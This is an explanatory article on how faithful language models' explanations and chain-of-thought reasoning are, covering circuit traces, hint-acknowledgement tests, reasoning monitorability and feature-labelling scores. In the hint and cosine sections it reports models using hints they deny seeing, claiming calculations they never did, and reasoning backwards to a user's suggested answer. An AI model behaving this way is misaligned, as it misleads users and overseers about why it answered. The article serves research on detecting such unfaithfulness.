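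When the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. This is a correct way to add the numbers, but it doesn't match the trace. Anthropic suggests that the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but has to learn to do arithmetic without that guidance.

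The researchers also found that the feature for last digits 6 and 9 helped Haiku predict the year 1995 in a reference to volume 36 of a journal. When they replaced this feature with one for last digits 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The tracing method captures only part of the computation, so Haiku might also carry the 1 in a part the method missed. Even if it does, its explanation is incomplete because it leaves out the estimate.

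### Hints that change the answer

Haiku explained the sum only after giving the answer, so the explanation can't have caused the answer. Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. If x is the prompt and r is this reasoning, the model draws its answer y from p(y | x, r). The reasoning can therefore affect the answer, but it may leave out other causes.

Turpin and colleagues tested for such omissions in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added features to prompts, such as a suggestion from a supposed expert, that favoured one answer. The models' answers shifted towards the favoured one, but their reasoning didn't mention the suggestion. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes later cases in which reasoning models used a hint to answer but wrote that they hadn't seen one.

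Later studies turned this into a measurement:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to one of the options.
3. If the hint changed the answer, check whether the reasoning acknowledges it.

The test measures how often a model's reasoning acknowledges a hint that influenced its answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1 in Anthropic's 2025 study of reasoning models. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so length does not indicate a complete explanation. When further training made models exploit hints more often, they acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

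Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. The rates ranged across model families from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than model size did. The rate was 53.9% with sycophancy hints, which invite the model to agree with someone's suggestion.

These rates depend heavily on the test. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence 59% of the time, well above the 39% in Anthropic's study. A DeepSeek model without reasoning training did so 7% of the time. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. The rates also depend on the method for deciding what counts as an acknowledgement.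 When Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 influenced answers, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

Random variation can also make a model look less faithful than it is. Young's 41,832 runs correspond to one run per model and question without a hint, and one with each of the six hints. Even at temperature zero, a hosted model can give different answers to identical requests. Suppose a hint moves 10% of a model's answers to the suggested option, and another 2% would have moved there anyway. The hint then had no effect on one-sixth of the answers it appears to have influenced, so a model that acknowledged every real influence, and only those, would score only 83%.

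Users may see less of the reasoning than researchers do, and those who read only the final answer will miss most of the acknowledgements. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models systematically suppress them, but the evidence doesn't show this, because a final answer is usually a short summary that leaves out most of the reasoning.

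*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might make a model examine option C first, and the steps it then writes might lead it to choose C. The reasoning would correctly show how the model reached C but leave out why it started there. The hint test detects the omission, but it doesn't show that the written steps had no effect.

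### When a task requires written reasoning

A model does a limited amount of computation for each token. If a calculation needs more steps than that allows, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them later. To multiply two four-digit numbers, for example, it might have to write out the partial products before adding them. These written products help cause the answer, and an observer can read them. A model can choose option C because of a hint without writing anything down first, so hint tests may underestimate how informative reasoning is on harder tasks.

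An older test of faithfulness compared a model's answers with and without written reasoning. Researchers treated an unchanged answer as a sign that the reasoning had been written to fit an answer the model would have given anyway. By this measure, faithfulness rose with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then fell. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) examined whether this pattern held beyond the one model family in the original study. As its title suggests, a low score may partly reflect accuracy, because a capable model can often answer an easy question without written reasoning but might depend on it for a harder one.

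Comparing accuracy with and without reasoning gives a rough measure of this dependence. If a model answers 5% of questions correctly without written reasoning and 90% with it, the reasoning was necessary for at least 85 of every 100 questions. The extra tokens might help by giving the model more computation, whatever they contain. An analyst can test this by replacing the reasoning with meaningless text of the same length.

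Anthropic's 2025 traces partly support the argument but also show a limit. When Claude needed the square root of 0.64, its written reasoning matched the trace, which included finding the square root of 64. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it couldn't calculate, it claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers found no evidence of. In one version, the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so Claude worked backwards and gave the cosine as 0.8. A difficult task therefore makes written reasoning more informative only if the model can do the task by writing out the steps.

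A model's reasoning can also be useful to an overseer without being a complete explanation. Young cites Baker and colleagues' argument that reasoning may remain highly informative for monitoring as long as it correlates with the behaviour the overseer is looking for. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, though the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that require less reasoning.

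### Models that label another model's features

Researchers also use language models to explain the internal features of other models, because a sparse autoencoder can produce far more features than people have time to label. One model reads texts that strongly activate a feature and writes a label for it. A second model then uses the label to predict how active the feature will be on a set of texts. The correlation between the predicted and actual activity is the *simulation score*. A perfect label would score 1 and a useless one about 0, while a negative score means the predictions tend to be higher where the actual activity is lower.

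van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested how repeatable these scores are. For each feature, they made five random draws of ten texts from the 100 that activated it most, and produced a new label and score each time. The table shows the results for feature 2208 of Pythia-160M, a small open model. In the *detection* test, the second model uses the label to separate texts that activate the feature from texts that don't, and a score of 0.5 is chance.

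| Draw | Simulation score | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.251 | 0.650 |
| 2 | 0.729 | 0.650 |
| 3 | 0.498 | 0.650 |
| 4 | −0.008 | 0.650 |
| 5 | −0.177 | 0.650 |

All five labels described equations and algebraic expressions, and their embeddings had an average similarity of 0.964. The first, second and fourth labels had the same wording in the paper's examples, yet their simulation scores ranged from −0.008 to 0.729. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore attribute the variation to the texts used for scoring. Rewording the labels but keeping the same texts left the scores fairly stable, which supports this explanation.

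Across all the Pythia features tested, the average simulation score was 0.522 in the third draw and −0.124 in the fifth. For Apertus-8B, a much larger model, the averages were 0.459 and −0.128. Luck in choosing texts for individual features should mostly average out over more than 150 features, so something common to a whole draw, such as the order of the texts, probably also caused part of the variation.

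The features' rankings were also unstable between draws, which a shift that affected every feature equally wouldn't cause. The ten features with the highest simulation scores in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as expected by chance. A researcher who used one draw to choose which features to study would probably choose different ones using another.

A label can also score well while describing only part of a feature. For another Pythia feature, the labelling model produced a label about bacteria and infection from general text, and one about computer viruses from code. Their simulation scores were 0.874 and 0.793. The feature may respond to a broader idea of infection, which neither label captures.

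### Testing a written explanation

An explanation should help people predict what the model will do when the input changes. Suppose the user pastes a newsletter into the prompt, and the model writes that it took "March 12" from there. An analyst can change the date in the newsletter to April 3, run both versions many times, and see whether the answers change to match. To measure how much the explanation helps, the analyst also needs to know how well people predict the answers without it. If they are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 82% with it, the explanation has helped very little.

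This test can't distinguish between two methods that give the same results. Haiku's explanation that it carries the 1 predicts the right answer to every sum, so it would pass whenever Haiku added correctly. Even a wrong answer might not show that the explanation is false. If Haiku answered 85 instead of 95, it might have failed to carry the 1, or its estimate might have been ten too low.

An analyst can test whether an explanation is consistent by keeping the answer fixed and asking for the explanation many times. If some explanations cite a newsletter and others a biography, at least some of them are wrong or incomplete. For reasoning written before the answer, the analyst can also resample individual steps and see how the distribution of answers changes. But a model can repeat the same false explanation every time, as it might when it claims to have carried the 1. Consistent wording also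 did not stabilise the scores for feature 2208.

In an intervention, the analyst changes a supposed cause and checks whether the answer changes as the explanation predicts. The analyst can do this in the written reasoning, for example by replacing one partial product in a multiplication with a wrong number. If the final answer changes to match, the model used that number. If it doesn't, the model may have ignored the number, corrected it, or reached the answer another way.

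Researchers with access to a model's activations can change those instead. A model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas might explain that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. When Anthropic's researchers replaced the "Texas" features inside Claude with "California" ones, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, as it should if that explanation is accurate. Such an experiment can miss causes outside the features researchers have identified, and finding those features is slow. In 2025, understanding the traced computation took a few hours of human effort even for prompts of a few dozen words.
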